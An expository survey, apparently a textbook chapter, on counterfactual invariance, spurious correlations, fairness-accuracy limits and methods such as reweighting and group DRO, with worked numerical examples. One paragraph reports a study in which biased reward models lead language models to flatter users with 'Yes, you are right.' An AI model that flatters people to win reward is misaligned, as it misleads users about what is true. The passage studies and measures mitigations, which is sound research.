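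It can be hard to tell whether the label causes the text or the text causes the label. Eisenstein points out that a writer may have had the label in mind while writing, but an annotator has to read the text to arrive at a label. Knowing how the recorded label was produced helps. If the reviewer chose a rating before writing, that rating is a cause of the text, whereas a sentiment label that a stranger assigned later is an effect of it.

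### Which independence follows

An invariant predictor uses only the N-free part, so any independence between that part and N also holds between its predictions and N. To find such an independence, we trace the paths between that part and N in the causal graph. A path is closed at a variable where two of its arrows meet, unless we look only at cases with the same value of that variable. At every other variable, the path is open unless we fix the value in this way.

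When the target Y causes the input X, Y affects the part of X that N does not affect and is also associated with N. The only open path between that part and N runs through Y, so conditioning on Y blocks it. An invariant predictor must therefore satisfy f(X) ⊥ N | Y.

When the input causes the target and a confounder connects N with Y, the arrows from the N-free part of the input and from the confounder meet at Y. This closes the path between the N-free part and N, so an invariant predictor must satisfy f(X) ⊥ N. Conditioning on Y would open the path and create a correlation between the two.

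Requiring conditional independence here can reject a model that ignores tone and accept one that depends on it. Suppose half of all reviews are detailed (C = 1), and half of each kind are about books and half about clothing. A review is helpful if it is detailed or about a book. Upbeat people review all the books and less cheerful people review all the clothing, so the reviews with an upbeat tone (N) are exactly the book reviews. C and N are independent. But among helpful reviews, all of those with a flat tone are detailed, compared with only half of the upbeat ones, so a model that uses C alone fails the conditional test. The rule "detailed or upbeat" passes because it is always right on the training data. If the upbeat people later review the clothing and the others review the books, this rule's accuracy falls from 100% to 50%, while the model that uses C alone stays at 75%.

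The third case is prediction in the causal direction with selection, where the chance that an example enters the dataset depends on Y and N. Using only the selected examples opens the path from the N-free part through Y and the selection to N. Fixing Y closes this path, so the right condition is again f(X) ⊥ N | Y. But fixing Y can also open a path through the mixed part, so this result requires a purely spurious association. If confounding and selection both operate in the causal direction, the theorem gives neither independence condition.

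The running example could have arisen through selection. Suppose Y agrees with C 75% of the time, N is an unrelated coin toss, and we keep every case in which N matches Y but only a quarter of the others. N then agrees with Y 80% of the time, and C and N are independent given Y, just as they would be if Y had caused both.

### More complicated data

Veitch and colleagues assume that the N-free part and N have no common cause of their own. If they do have one, the method may remove more information than necessary. Kaur, Kıcıman and Sharma (2022), in *Modeling the Data-Generating Process is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, consider such a case, in which the core features vary between environments, for example because more women visit one hospital than another. The independence conditions then hold only within each environment.

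They also allow several nuisance variables at once, including ones that the target causes, for which conditional independence is correct. They prove that no single fixed condition works for every kind of shift. In one test, they changed the colours and rotations of handwritten digits. The strength of the correlation between colour and label varied between environments, while rotation varied independently of the label. A method that chose a condition for each nuisance was 54.1% accurate in a new environment. The best of the four older methods tested reached 39.6%, below the 50% expected from guessing. The older methods' conditions use the environment rather than the colour, so some of the improvement may come from giving the new method the colour labels.

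Kaur and colleagues show that data from several environments can sometimes reveal the causal structure. This requires that the builders have recorded all the nuisance variables, that those correlated with the target are all related to it in the same way, and that the core features don't vary between environments. Under these conditions, if Y is independent of the environment given N, the association comes from selection. If not, but X is independent of the environment given N and Y, the target causes the nuisance. Otherwise, the association comes from a confounder. When the core features do vary between environments, the data can't distinguish these cases, and the builders have to rely on what they know about how the data arose.

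*Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness* (Anthis and Veitch, 2023) adds a third condition, calibration, which requires Y to be independent of N among cases with the same prediction. This is the right condition when selection depends on the predictors and not on the target, as when a bank has repayment records only for its customers, and people's finances and demographic group determine whether they become customers. The paper also considers errors in the recorded target. If race affects whether the police record a crime but not whether someone commits one, counterfactual invariance implies marginal independence.

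They tested these cases on the Adult income data with a simulated protected group. With errors in the recorded target, an ordinary model was 82.8% accurate on the biased data and 80.3% on unbiased data. A counterfactually fair model was less accurate on the biased data (77.0%) but more accurate on the unbiased data (82.0%). With selection on the predictors, the two models' accuracies were within 0.01 percentage points of each other on both the biased and unbiased data.

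### When the best invariant predictor stays best

Counterfactual invariance is useful for prediction only if a good invariant model remains good after the distribution shifts. Veitch and colleagues study shifts that change only the confounder's distribution or the selection rule, leaving the causal graph and the share of each target value unchanged. Under squared loss or log loss, the best invariant predictor is the conditional mean of Y given the N-free part (for a yes-or-no target, the probability of yes). The best invariant predictor therefore stays the same after the shift if this conditional mean doesn't change.

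When the target causes the input, the shift never changes the distribution of the target given the N-free part of the input. By Bayes' rule, this distribution depends only on the share of each target value and on how the N-free part is distributed for each value, and the shift affects neither. The same argument works for selection in the causal direction if the association is purely spurious.

Confounding needs a further assumption. A confounder can change how the N-free part relates to the target, and no training data from one environment would then reveal the relation in the next. Suppose book buyers reward detail and clothing buyers dislike it, so that Y = C for books and Y = −C for clothing, where C is a fair coin with values +1 and −1. If books make up 90% of the training data, a model that predicts C is 90% accurate. If they later make up 10%, it is 10% accurate, although it never used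 N and the share of helpful reviews hasn't changed. Veitch and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the association is purely spurious and that the confounder's effect is simply added to that of the N-free part:

Y = g(N-free part) + h(confounder) + noise.

| How the data arose | Independence to require | Best invariant predictor stays best if |
|---|---|---|
| The target causes the input | Conditional on Y | No further condition |
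| The input causes the target, with confounding | Marginal | The association is purely spurious and the effects add |
| The input causes the target, with selection | Conditional on Y, if the association is purely spurious | The association is purely spurious |

"Best" here means best among invariant predictors. A model that isn't invariant may do better in a particular environment, as the model that follows N does in the running example while the correlation holds. The strongest argument for invariance is that the best invariant predictor can be minimax, meaning that its highest risk over all the allowed shifts is as low as possible. Veitch and colleagues prove that it is minimax if it meets the conditions in the table, the association is purely spurious and the data satisfy overlap. Overlap means that every value of N that occurs with one target value also occurs with another.

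The proof shows that any competitor to the invariant predictor does worse than it in some environment. If a model gains by using N, it gains on particular combinations of N and Y. Overlap ensures that the data also contain cases with the same N and a different Y, on which the model does worse than the invariant predictor. A new selection rule could pick out those cases, and the model would then have the higher risk. This argument fails without overlap. If N = +1 has only occurred with Y = +1, inferring Y = +1 from N = +1 remains correct however the data are reselected.

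### Information that is useful everywhere

When the association isn't purely spurious, invariance can discard information that would help in every environment. In an example from Veitch and colleagues, the target Y and the nuisance N are each 0 or 1, and the input is 1 if both are 1 and 0 otherwise. When Y is 1, changing N changes the input, so an invariant predictor must give the same output for both inputs. Yet an input of 1 proves that Y is 1, whatever the correlation between N and Y. If Y and N are independent fair coins, the best constant guess is 50% accurate and the best guess from the input is 75% accurate.

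Medical data can have this structure. Makar and D'Amour (2022), in *Fairness and robustness in anti-causal prediction*, give the example of electrocardiograms, in which heart conditions look very different in children and adults. A pattern that indicates disease only in adults would belong to the mixed part. A model that had to ignore every effect of age could not use that pattern, even if it indicated the same thing in every hospital.

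### Testing the two conditions on text

Veitch and colleagues tested the theory by fine-tuning BERT, a language model, with either a marginal or a conditional penalty on differences in its predictions between values of N. The marginal penalty compares all cases, and the conditional penalty compares only cases with the same target.

Their first test used 100,000 clothing reviews. For each review they tossed a coin, N, and used the result to choose which of two meaningless suffixes to attach to common words such as "the". They then resampled the reviews so that the coin agreed with the rating, high or low, only 30% of the time. The rating came before the text, so the theory favours the conditional penalty. Because the coin affected only the suffixes, swapping them produced exact counterfactual reviews. With the conditional penalty, the swap changed 1.4% of predicted labels. The best result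 with the marginal penalty was 2.8%, and strong marginal penalties also lowered accuracy on ordinary reviews.

The second test used the star rating as a proxy for tone. In the causal version the model predicted helpful votes, and in the anti-causal version it predicted whether the product had a "Clothing" tag. The researchers adjusted both datasets so that tone and target agreed 30% of the time, then changed the tone of test reviews by swapping positive and negative adjectives. The penalty that matched the causal structure made predictions less sensitive to the swap. On the anti-causal data, predictions were more sensitive with the marginal penalty than with no penalty. This may be because the N-free part was correlated with tone through the target, so a model could satisfy the marginal condition by using tone to cancel that correlation.

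The researchers also varied how often tone and target agreed in the test data. Without a penalty, accuracy fell steeply as agreement rose, and in the helpful-votes data it was worse than chance at 80% agreement. With the matching penalty, accuracy fell much less, but the models were somewhat less accurate on data like the training data. The experiments support the theory under favourable conditions, since the researchers set the strength of each association themselves. Swapping adjectives also changes only part of a review's tone.

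The third test used an association that the researchers hadn't created. In MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, the model decides whether the second sentence contradicts the first, follows from it, or does neither. Pairs whose second sentence contains a negation word such as "not" are much more likely to be contradictions. The dataset's creators gave annotators a label and asked them to write a sentence to fit it, so the target causes the input. As the theory predicts, the conditional penalty greatly improved worst-group accuracy and lowered overall accuracy only slightly, while the marginal penalty did not improve worst-group accuracy. Too strong a conditional penalty made the model give the same answer for every pair, which trivially satisfies the independence condition but has a worst-group accuracy of zero.

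*Beyond Reward Hacking* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) applied the same approach to reward models, which score a language model's responses during training. Annotators may prefer responses that agree with them, and the language model then learns to flatter. To test this, the researchers added "Yes, you are right." to the preferred response with 80% probability and to the rejected one with 20%. They then trained language models with different reward models and sampled 50 responses to each test prompt. With an ordinary reward model, all 50 responses contained the phrase for 92.7% of prompts. The marginal penalty reduced that share to 62.6%, and the conditional penalty reduced it to 19.8%.

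The causal graph in that paper implies marginal independence, but in these data the target caused the nuisance, because the researchers inserted the phrase after they knew which response was preferred. The rule from Kaur and colleagues requires conditional independence in that case, so this result need not be evidence against the theory.

Other results from Wang and colleagues are harder to explain. They filtered film reviews so that positive sentiment went with a particular concept, such as music, which should again favour the conditional penalty. It produced less bias than the marginal penalty, but its accuracy was only 55–69%, compared with 85–90% for the marginal penalty and 70–78% for no penalty. Training with the right independence condition therefore doesn't guarantee an accurate model.

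### Negation words

Negation is an unusual nuisance because a model often needs it to find the answer. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, give the example of a sentence saying that a differential compounds to a hefty sum over time, followed by "The differential will not grow". Without "not", the second sentence no longer contradicts the first, but "not" alone doesn't make a sentence a contradiction.

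Joshi and colleagues describe this with two probabilities. The probability of necessity is the chance that replacing a feature would change the label, among examples that have both the feature and the label. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature would produce the label, among examples that have neither. Negation has high necessity and low sufficiency. From 20 randomly chosen examples, they estimated a necessity of 0.8 for negation, 0.7 for word overlap between the two sentences, and 0 for an artificial nuisance, a pair of exclamation marks. The sample is small, but the gap between 0 and the other two estimates is large.

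Two common ways of discarding a nuisance have different effects when the nuisance is necessary. The first is to balance the data so that N and Y are independent. Joshi and colleagues trained models on balanced sentence pairs with high word overlap and tested them on pairs with low overlap. The models did poorly, especially on pairs where the second sentence follows from the first, which may take different knowledge to recognize when the wording differs. In the same test with exclamation marks, performance hardly changed. Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024) found more generally, in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, that balancing often fails to remove the unwanted dependence from the causal graph and can interfere with other remedies such as penalties.

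The second way is to remove the nuisance from the representation. Joshi and colleagues repeatedly deleted the directions in a network's representation from which a linear classifier could recover N. By the time they had largely removed word overlap, accuracy had dropped sharply on high-overlap pairs whose second sentence did not follow from the first. Removing negation eventually caused a sudden drop too, but removing the exclamation marks had little effect.

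Joshi and colleagues conclude that invariance is the wrong aim for such features, whereas Veitch and colleagues improved worst-group accuracy by penalising dependence on negation. The two results are compatible because they involve different changes to the text. Deleting "not" from a finished sentence can change the correct label. Veitch and colleagues treat the word as a proxy for the author's intention to use negation, so their counterfactual is a rewritten sentence with the same label. For example, an annotator asked to write a contradiction without negation could write "The differential will shrink".

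A perfect reader would give the same answer to both versions while still relying on "not" whenever it appears. Conditional independence allows this, since a perfect predictor always satisfies it, but removing negation from the representation would leave the model unable to tell "will grow" from "will not grow". If the label instead came from someone who read the finished text, negation would be a cause of the label, and invariance to it would discard information the model needs.

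### What passing an independence test establishes

All these implications run from counterfactual invariance to independence. The reverse inference fails because, as Fawkes and Evans (2023) prove in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, no set of independence conditions limits how often changing N would change a prediction.

Their simplest example has a yes-or-no nuisance N and a yes-or-no prediction. For each case, the prediction must be always no, always yes, a copy of N or the reverse of N. Suppose the model answers yes half the time for each value of N. This would happen if half the cases were always yes and half always no, in which case changing N would never change a prediction. The same frequencies would arise if half the cases copied N and half reversed it, as in the earlier model that multiplies N by an unrelated coin toss S, but then changing N would flip every prediction.

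Fawkes and Evans also prove that, in almost all causal models with discrete variables, the only invariant predictors are functions of variables that N does not affect, directly or indirectly. If N affects every input variable, only constant predictors are invariant. "Almost all" means that if we drew the model's probabilities at random, the chance of an exception would be zero. But real data needn't resemble a random draw. The reviews with artificial suffixes are an exception, because removing the suffixes recovers text that N did not affect.

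Anthis and Veitch assume faithfulness to show that invariance is equivalent to the matching independence. Faithfulness means that variables are independent only when the causal graph implies it, and never because effects happen to cancel. The common defence of this assumption, that exact cancellation would be a remarkable coincidence, is weaker for a trained predictor, because training with a penalty on dependence favours any solution that removes the dependence, including cancellation.

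Passing the test can still guarantee something useful about accuracy. Makar and D'Amour consider data in which the target and the nuisance cause the input, and the same shifts as Puli and colleagues, in which only P(N | Y) changes. The model's risk is

Risk = Σ P(y) Σ P(n | y) · r(n, y),

where the first sum is over target values, the second is over nuisance values, and r(n, y) is the average loss among cases with N = n and Y = y. Conditional independence makes r(n, y) the same for every n. The shift changes only the weights P(n | y), which add up to 1 for each y, so the risk stays the same.

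This guarantee doesn't require counterfactual invariance. The model that outputs N × S isn't invariant, but its accuracy is 50% at every correlation between N and Y, so accuracy can be stable without being good. Makar and D'Amour also show that, when the association is purely spurious, the most accurate model with stable risk satisfies conditional independence. That model violates marginal independence whenever N and Y are correlated, except in trivial cases, so requiring marginal independence here reduces accuracy.

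They tested this on 21,232 chest X-ray studies, with pneumonia as the target and the patient's sex as the nuisance. In the training data, 90% of pneumonia patients were women and 90% of healthy patients were men. A standard network did best on test data with the same imbalance, but its performance fell quickly as the imbalance changed. Models that came closer to conditional independence performed more consistently, as the theorem predicts.

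Marginal independence offers no such general guarantee when the input causes the target. In the earlier example, buyers reward detail in book reviews and dislike it in clothing reviews. If half the reviews are about books, and only those have an upbeat tone (N = +1), a model that predicts C × N is always right and its predictions are independent of N. If only the clothing reviews later have an upbeat tone, the same model is always wrong.

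Builders can measure sensitivity to N directly if they can produce counterfactual inputs. In *Counterfactual Marginalisation*, Ibrahim, Warr and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to create 16 versions of each chest X-ray, covering two sexes at eight ages each, and compared a classifier's predictions across them. They trained one classifier on data with a strong artificial link between sex and disease. On a balanced set of real images, its log loss was 0.443, almost the same as an ordinary classifier's 0.444. Averaged over the generated versions, its loss was 0.699, compared with 0.594 for the ordinary classifier. In a test on images from another dataset, even the ordinary classifier's decision differed between the real image and a generated version 14.3% of the time. Some of those changes may come from flaws in the generated images, and Ibrahim and colleagues caution that the method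 depends on how realistic and causally accurate the generator is.

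## The accuracy lost when predictions must be independent of the variable

Marginal independence can lower accuracy even when the input reveals the target exactly. Suppose a lender's records show for certain who will repay a loan (Y = 1) and who will not (Y = 0). Half of the applicants belong to a group (N = 1) in which 80% repay, and half to a group (N = 0) in which 20% repay, so N equals Y for 80% of applicants. A model that predicts every repayment correctly from the records approves 80% of one group and 20% of the other, but marginal independence requires equal approval rates.

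### The limit on accuracy

Let D be the difference in the rate of Y = 1 between the two values of N, here 0.6. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, prove that under marginal independence the error rates of the two groups add up to at least D. Within a group, the share of applicants the model approves can differ from the share who repay only if the model makes mistakes, so the group's error rate is at least the difference between those shares. Marginal independence gives both groups the same approval rate, p, so the two error rates add up to at least

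|p − 0.8| + |p − 0.2| ≥ 0.6.

Since the groups are equally large, the overall error rate is at least 30% and accuracy is at most 70%.

The lender can reach 70% accuracy with any approval rate between 20% and 80%, but the rate determines which applicants it misjudges. At a 50% approval rate, the lender turns down three in eight of the people in the first group who would have repaid, and lends to three in eight of the people in the second group who won't repay. At 80%, its only mistakes are loans to people in the second group who won't repay.

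The bound does not depend on the sizes of the groups, so overall accuracy can stay high if the errors are concentrated in the smaller group. In the Adult income data, 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women earn at least $50,000 a year, so D is 0.197. A model with perfect information could satisfy marginal independence by misclassifying 19.7% of the women and none of the men. Because women make up 32.7% of the sample, its overall error rate would be 6.4%. However the errors are divided between the groups, at least one group has an error rate of D/2 or more.

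If the approval rates are allowed to differ by up to some gap, the two error rates must add up to at least D minus that gap. In the lending example, allowing a gap of 20 percentage points raises the highest possible accuracy from 70% to 80%.

### The limit on information

Zhao, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Fundamental Limits and Tradeoffs in Invariant Representation Learning*, ask how much information a representation R can keep about the target if it must be independent of N. When Y and N each have two values and X determines both, the answer is

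max I(Y; R) = H(Y) − D · H(N).

R can keep everything when Y and N are independent (D = 0) and nothing when N always equals Y (D = 1). In the lending example, R can keep 1 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.4 bits of the 1 bit in the records.

A representation R with three values, "yes", "no" and "unsure", reaches this limit. In the group where 80% repay, everyone who won't repay gets "no", a random quarter of those who will repay get "yes", and the rest get "unsure". In the other group, everyone who will repay gets "yes", a random quarter of those who won't get "no", and the rest get "unsure". Both groups then have 20% "yes", 20% "no" and 60% "unsure", so R carries no information about N. "Yes" and "no" are always right, while "unsure" covers equal numbers of people who will and won't repay. R therefore determines whether someone will repay in 40% of cases and gives no information about it in the other 60%,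 so it carries 0.4 bits of information about repayment. Guessing in the unsure cases gives an accuracy of 40% + 30% = 70%, so R also reaches Zhao and Gordon's limit.

Zhao and colleagues give a general version in which R is spread evenly between 0 and 1 in both groups, and Y is 1 whenever R is below the group's own rate of Y = 1. If R is below both rates or above both, it determines Y. If R falls between them, which happens with probability D, Y depends entirely on the group. Because R is independent of the group, the remaining uncertainty about Y is H(N) in these cases and D · H(N) averaged over all values of R.

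The proof that no representation can do better adds a random number that, together with R and N, determines Y. Knowing this number can only help the model. Because the groups' rates of Y = 1 differ by D, in at least a share D of cases the same values of R and the random number give Y = 1 in one group and Y = 0 in the other. In those cases, the model can predict Y only as well as it can guess N.

The limit is strictest when the groups are the same size, since H(N) is then highest. If one group is very small, a model can achieve independence by degrading its predictions for that group alone, which lowers average accuracy only slightly.

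This argument doesn't assume that X determines Y, so the bound also holds for noisy targets, though it may not be achievable for them. In a footnote, Zhao and colleagues describe D · H(N) as a loss added to the unavoidable error from noise, but the two don't always add. In the three-bit running example, noise leaves 0.60 bits of uncertainty and D · H(N) is also 0.60 bits, so their sum exceeds the 1 bit of uncertainty that a model with no input would have.

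### Squared loss and partial independence

For numerical targets, Zhao and colleagues use a weaker condition than independence: R must not help to predict the mean of N. They prove that the squared error is then at least

ρ² · Var(Y),

where ρ is the correlation between Y and N, and Var(Y) is the variance of Y. This is the part of the target's variance that a linear regression on N would explain.

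The limit is exact when Y and N are linear functions of features with a joint Gaussian distribution. In that case, the residual R from regressing Y on N reaches the limit. R is uncorrelated with N, which for jointly Gaussian variables implies independence, and its variance is 1 − ρ² times that of Y.

For other distributions, the unavoidable loss can be larger. In the lending example, ρ is 0.6, so the bound is 36% of the variance. The three-valued representation loses 60%, and no other representation independent of N loses less.

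Builders may be willing to let R carry a little information about N. Let α be the share of N's variance that R may explain. For α between 0 and ρ², and with ρ taken as positive, the bound in the paper simplifies to

share of Y's variance kept ≤ (ρ√α + √((1 − ρ²)(1 − α)))².

This is also exact in the Gaussian case. With ρ = 0.6 it gives the following trade-off.

| Share of N's variance that R may explain | Smallest possible loss, as a share of Y's variance |
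|---|---|
| 0% | 36% |
| 1% | 27% |
| 5% | 16% |
| 10% | 10% |
| 36% | 0% |

Allowing R to explain 1% of N's variance recovers a quarter of the loss. Exact independence is therefore a poor choice for builders who could tolerate a slight dependence. The limit on accuracy, by contrast, improves by the same amount with each extra point of gap between the approval rates.

### Certifying that a representation is suboptimal

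Zhao and colleagues also derive a test of whether a learned representation could be better. They call a representation R suboptimal if another contains more information about Y and no more about N, or less about N and no less about Y.

The test starts from two extreme representations. The first is the best one that is independent of N, which keeps 0.4 bits about Y in the lending example. The second keeps everything about Y, so it must also carry at least the I(N; Y) bits that Y contains about N. Setting R = Y achieves this minimum, which is 0.28 bits in the example.

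Builders can also mix the two. For each case they toss a weighted coin to decide which representation to use, and record the result of the toss as part of R. The information about Y and about N are then weighted averages of the two extremes, so every combination on the straight line between them is achievable. A representation is suboptimal if it falls on the wrong side of this line:

I(N; R) / I(N; Y) + H(Y | R) / (D · H(N)) > 1.

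Suppose a learned representation in the lending example contains 0.6 bits about Y and 0.2 bits about N. The left-hand side is 0.72 + 0.67 = 1.39, so the representation is suboptimal. A mixture with the same 0.2 bits about N would keep 0.83 bits about Y. A result of 1 or less doesn't prove that a representation is optimal, because the paper doesn't rule out better combinations beyond the line for classification.

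Every quantity in the test can be estimated from data. When R can take only a limited number of values, the probability of a false certificate falls exponentially with sample size for any fixed margin above 1.

Four representations of the Adult data, with income as the target and gender as the nuisance, all failed the test. An ordinary neural network kept 0.216 bits about income and 0.092 bits about gender. A network trained to hide gender kept 0.202 bits about income and 0.068 bits about gender. In theory, a representation could keep up to 0.628 bits about income and none about gender.

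These failures are weaker evidence than they look. The line between the extremes is achievable only if X determines Y and N, and the census attributes in Adult don't determine income. Even the network with no penalty reduced the 0.80 bits of uncertainty about income by only about a quarter. Much of the distance from the line may therefore come from noise that no representation could remove.

### What this implies for fairness constraints

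In the lending example, requiring conditional independence given Y, known as equalized odds, does not lower the maximum accuracy, because a perfect predictor always satisfies it. Demographic parity, which requires full independence, limits the lender to 70% accuracy.

Equalized odds can reduce accuracy when the input leaves some doubt about the target. Xu (2026), in *Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier*, considers inputs that are independent of N given Y, in data where every value of N occurs with every value of Y. A model that satisfies equalized odds exactly then does no better than the best model that ignores N. The running example meets these conditions. C and N together contain 0.40 bits about Y, but a model that satisfies equalized odds can use only the 0.19 bits in C, and its accuracy is at most 75% instead of 80%. Deleting N loses the same 0.21 bits.

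Demographic parity reduces accuracy more here too. The most accurate model that satisfies it follows C, except that it reverses its prediction in 3 of every 13 cases where C and N agree. It predicts +1 half the time for either value of N, and its accuracy is 62.3%. A model with access only to C could satisfy demographic parity only by ignoring C, and its accuracy would be 50%.

Xu also finds that removing the last of the dependence can lose the most information about Y. If builders may mix models at random, each further reduction in dependence loses at least as much information as the previous reduction of the same size. On Bank, a standard fairness dataset with about 45,000 records, the loss rose steeply as the dependence approached zero, and allowing a very small dependence recovered nearly all of the lost information.

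Zhao and Gordon's experiment on the Adult dataset shows a similar pattern for demographic parity. They trained a network with a penalty that rose when a second network could predict gender from the first network's features.

| Strength of penalty | Overall error | Gap in rate of high-income predictions | Gap in error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.7% | 18.9 points | 11.5 points |
| 1 | 16.2% | 11.3 points | 10.6 points |
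| 5 | 16.6% | 3.2 points | 10.6 points |
| 50 | 20.1% | 2.8 points | 11.2 points |

Removing most of the gap in predictions added about one point of error, and removing the last 0.4 points of the gap added another 3.5. Some of that final increase may have occurred because such a strong penalty makes training difficult. With a penalty of 5, the men's and women's error rates added up to 29.5%, far above the theoretical minimum of 16.5%, so that minimum wasn't the main source of error.

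The penalty hardly changed the difference between men's and women's error rates. Zhao and Gordon prove that representations with the same distribution in both groups lead to similar error rates if there is little noise and the best decision rule is nearly the same for each group. They attribute the remaining difference on Adult to violations of these conditions. Demographic parity in predictions therefore doesn't guarantee that a model is equally accurate for both groups.

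### When the loss might be worth accepting

All of these losses are relative to the distribution that produced the data. If the link between N and Y later changes, the constraint may improve accuracy enough to make up for the initial loss. Whether it does depends on how much the unconstrained model relies on N.

In the lending example, the constrained model never becomes as accurate as the unconstrained one. When the only change is in each group's share of the people who repay and of those who don't, the records still determine who will repay, so the unconstrained model stays 100% accurate. The constrained model's accuracy rises only from 70% to 92.5% if the agreement between N and Y falls from 80% to 20%.

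In the running example the best unconstrained model follows N, so the constraint can pay off.

| Model | N agrees with Y 80% | 50% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows N | 80% | 50% | 20% |
| Uses C alone | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Best under marginal independence in training | 62% | 69% | 76% |

The marginally independent model is more accurate than the one that follows N when agreement drops below about 66%. It is more accurate than the model that uses C alone only when agreement is below 25%, where its deliberate reversals happen to help. For this kind of shift, conditional independence gives most of the protection with a much smaller loss of accuracy. Marginal independence makes more sense when the input causes the target and a confounder connects the target with N, because the model can then use the core features in full and loses only N's information about the confounder.

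Another reply is that lower accuracy on the existing data may be the goal. Zhao and Gordon start from the concern that automated decisions will reproduce discrimination in historical records. If past discrimination lowered one group's recorded outcomes, a perfect predictor of those records would repeat the discrimination and still satisfy equalized odds. The limit then measures disagreement with the records, and predictions that disagree with them may still be right about what the builders care about, as Anthis and Veitch's simulation with errors in the recorded target illustrated.

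The theorems show that when the groups' recorded rates differ, any predictor that satisfies demographic parity must disagree with some of the records, however well it is trained. They don't establish whether the records are trustworthy. The same limit applies when N is the environment a case came from and target rates differ between environments.

### Computing the best achievable trade-off

Builders would like to know the lowest error possible on a real dataset at each level of dependence between the predictions and the variable. These limits are often called the Pareto frontier. *Fairness vs Performance* (2026) shows that the frontier's position depends on the population, the decision-maker's utilities and the measure of fairness, but not on the design of the algorithm. The same frontier therefore applies whether builders adjust the data, the training or the finished predictions.

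Sharma, Koç and colleagues (2026), in *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels*, estimate the frontier from only two facts about each case, its group and the probability that Y = 1. They don't need the inputs themselves. Without a constraint, the best cut-off for this probability is 50%. Under demographic parity, each group has its own cut-off:

1/2 + λ / (2 × group share) for one group and 1/2 − λ / (2 × group share) for the other.

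The number λ controls how far apart the cut-offs move. Sharma and colleagues prove that it never needs to exceed the share of the larger group, which limits the range to search. They repeatedly halve this range until the gap in positive predictions matches the one the builders will tolerate. They estimate the cut-offs on one part of the sample and the error on another, so that the cut-offs are not judged on the data used to set them. A similar formula covers equal opportunity, which requires only equal true positive rates.

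The theory assumes that the probabilities vary continuously within each group. In the lending example they are all 0 or 1, so no cut-off can produce intermediate approval rates and the lender has to randomise. In practice the probabilities must also be estimated. The researchers used logistic regression to do this on the Adult dataset, and the estimated frontier still had lower error than every competing method they tested. But a poor probability model could make the estimated frontier inaccurate, and the method does not correct probabilities that reproduce biased labels.

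Some model builders want to remove N before they know which target they will predict. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) proves that, if X takes finitely many values and determines N, a representation independent of N can keep at most H(X | N) bits about X. Reaching this limit requires the distributions of X given each value of N to match up to a relabelling of X's values. For example, if X has four equally likely values, two for N = 0 and two for N = 1, the builder can pair each value in one group with a value in the other and give both the same code. This keeps 1 of the 2 bits in X.

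How well a code predicts a particular target depends on which inputs are paired as well as on how many bits the code keeps. Suppose each group has one input with Y = 1 and one with Y = 0. Pairing inputs with the same Y and pairing inputs with different Y both keep 1 bit about X and none about N, but the first keeps all the information about Y and the second loses all of it. A method that preserves as much of the input as possible can therefore still discard the information a later model would use to predict the target.

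No formula gives the frontier for language-model representations. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) traces a curve by removing the nuisance gradually and measuring task performance along the way. Its method performed better than earlier ones at every level of removal. Removal reduced task performance less for representations from more capable models, which kept the nuisance and the target more separate to begin with. These curves show what existing methods achieve, so the true frontier may be better.

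## Removing a nuisance that is recorded in the data

When builders have recorded N for some or all of the training cases, they can discard it by changing which cases the model learns from, changing the training objective, or editing a representation the model has already learned. Each approach needs different data and fails in different circumstances.

### Balancing the data

The least work is to make N and Y independent in the training set. Reweighting does this by multiplying each case's loss by

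w = P(y) / P(y | n),

so that a case counts for more if its target is unusual for its nuisance value. In the running example, where N agrees with Y 80% of the time, a case in which they agree gets a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, and a case in which they disagree gets 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. In the weighted data, N matches Y half the time. C still matches Y 75% of the time, because the weights don't change how C is distributed for each combination of Y and N. The best model for the weighted data therefore uses C alone.

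Subsampling achieves the same balance by dropping cases from the larger groups. Of the 1,000 cases in the running example, it keeps 400, and N and Y disagree in half of them. Reweighting keeps all 1,000, but the uneven weights make averages noisier, about as noisy as an unweighted average over 640 cases. If N agreed with Y 95% of the time, subsampling would leave 100 cases and reweighting the equivalent of 190.

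Subsampling can still be a better choice than reweighting for large networks, because a network that fits every training case perfectly has zero loss on all of them, so the weights make no difference. Puli and colleagues cite evidence that subsampling produces more robust models than reweighting. Neither method can help if some combination of Y and N never occurs in the training data, and subsampling is useless if N has so many values that each one occurs only once. Khani and Liang's examples showed that a model trained on balanced data can still rely on N when there are few training cases.

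### Retraining the last layer

A network trained on unbalanced data may still compute the core features but give them too little weight in its last layer. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, 2022) proposes keeping such a network and retraining only its last layer, with the ordinary loss, on a small dataset in which the correlation doesn't hold. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) describes this step as a logistic regression on the network's features, using data balanced across groups.

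This needs far less data than training a whole network on balanced cases, and the builders need to know N only for the small dataset. Kirichenko reports that the method significantly reduced the reliance of large image models on backgrounds and textures in a few minutes on one graphics processor.

The new last layer can only use the features it receives. *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* (Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky, 2024) points out that networks sometimes discard important attributes before the last layer. In its experiments, retraining a classifier on features selected from all the layers significantly improved worst-group accuracy on several standard benchmarks.

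### Minimising the worst group's loss

Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, changes the objective for the whole network. The builders divide the training data into groups, usually one for each combination of Y and N, and look for the model f that achieves

min over f of max over groups g of E[ℓ(f(X), Y) | g].

In the running example, this selects the model that uses C alone. For a given value of N, the model has to predict well both when Y is +1 and when Y is −1, so it doesn't help to favor the value of Y that is more common with that N. C predicts Y correctly 75% of the time in all four groups, and no model can do better than that in its worst group.

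Sagawa and colleagues found that group DRO on its own fails for large networks, for the same reason that reweighting does. Once a network fits all its training cases, the worst group's training loss is close to zero, and accuracy is poor only on new cases from that group. They therefore penalized large weights more strongly than usual, or stopped training early. Worst-group accuracy then rose by 10 to 40 percentage points on one language task and two image tasks, while average accuracy stayed high.

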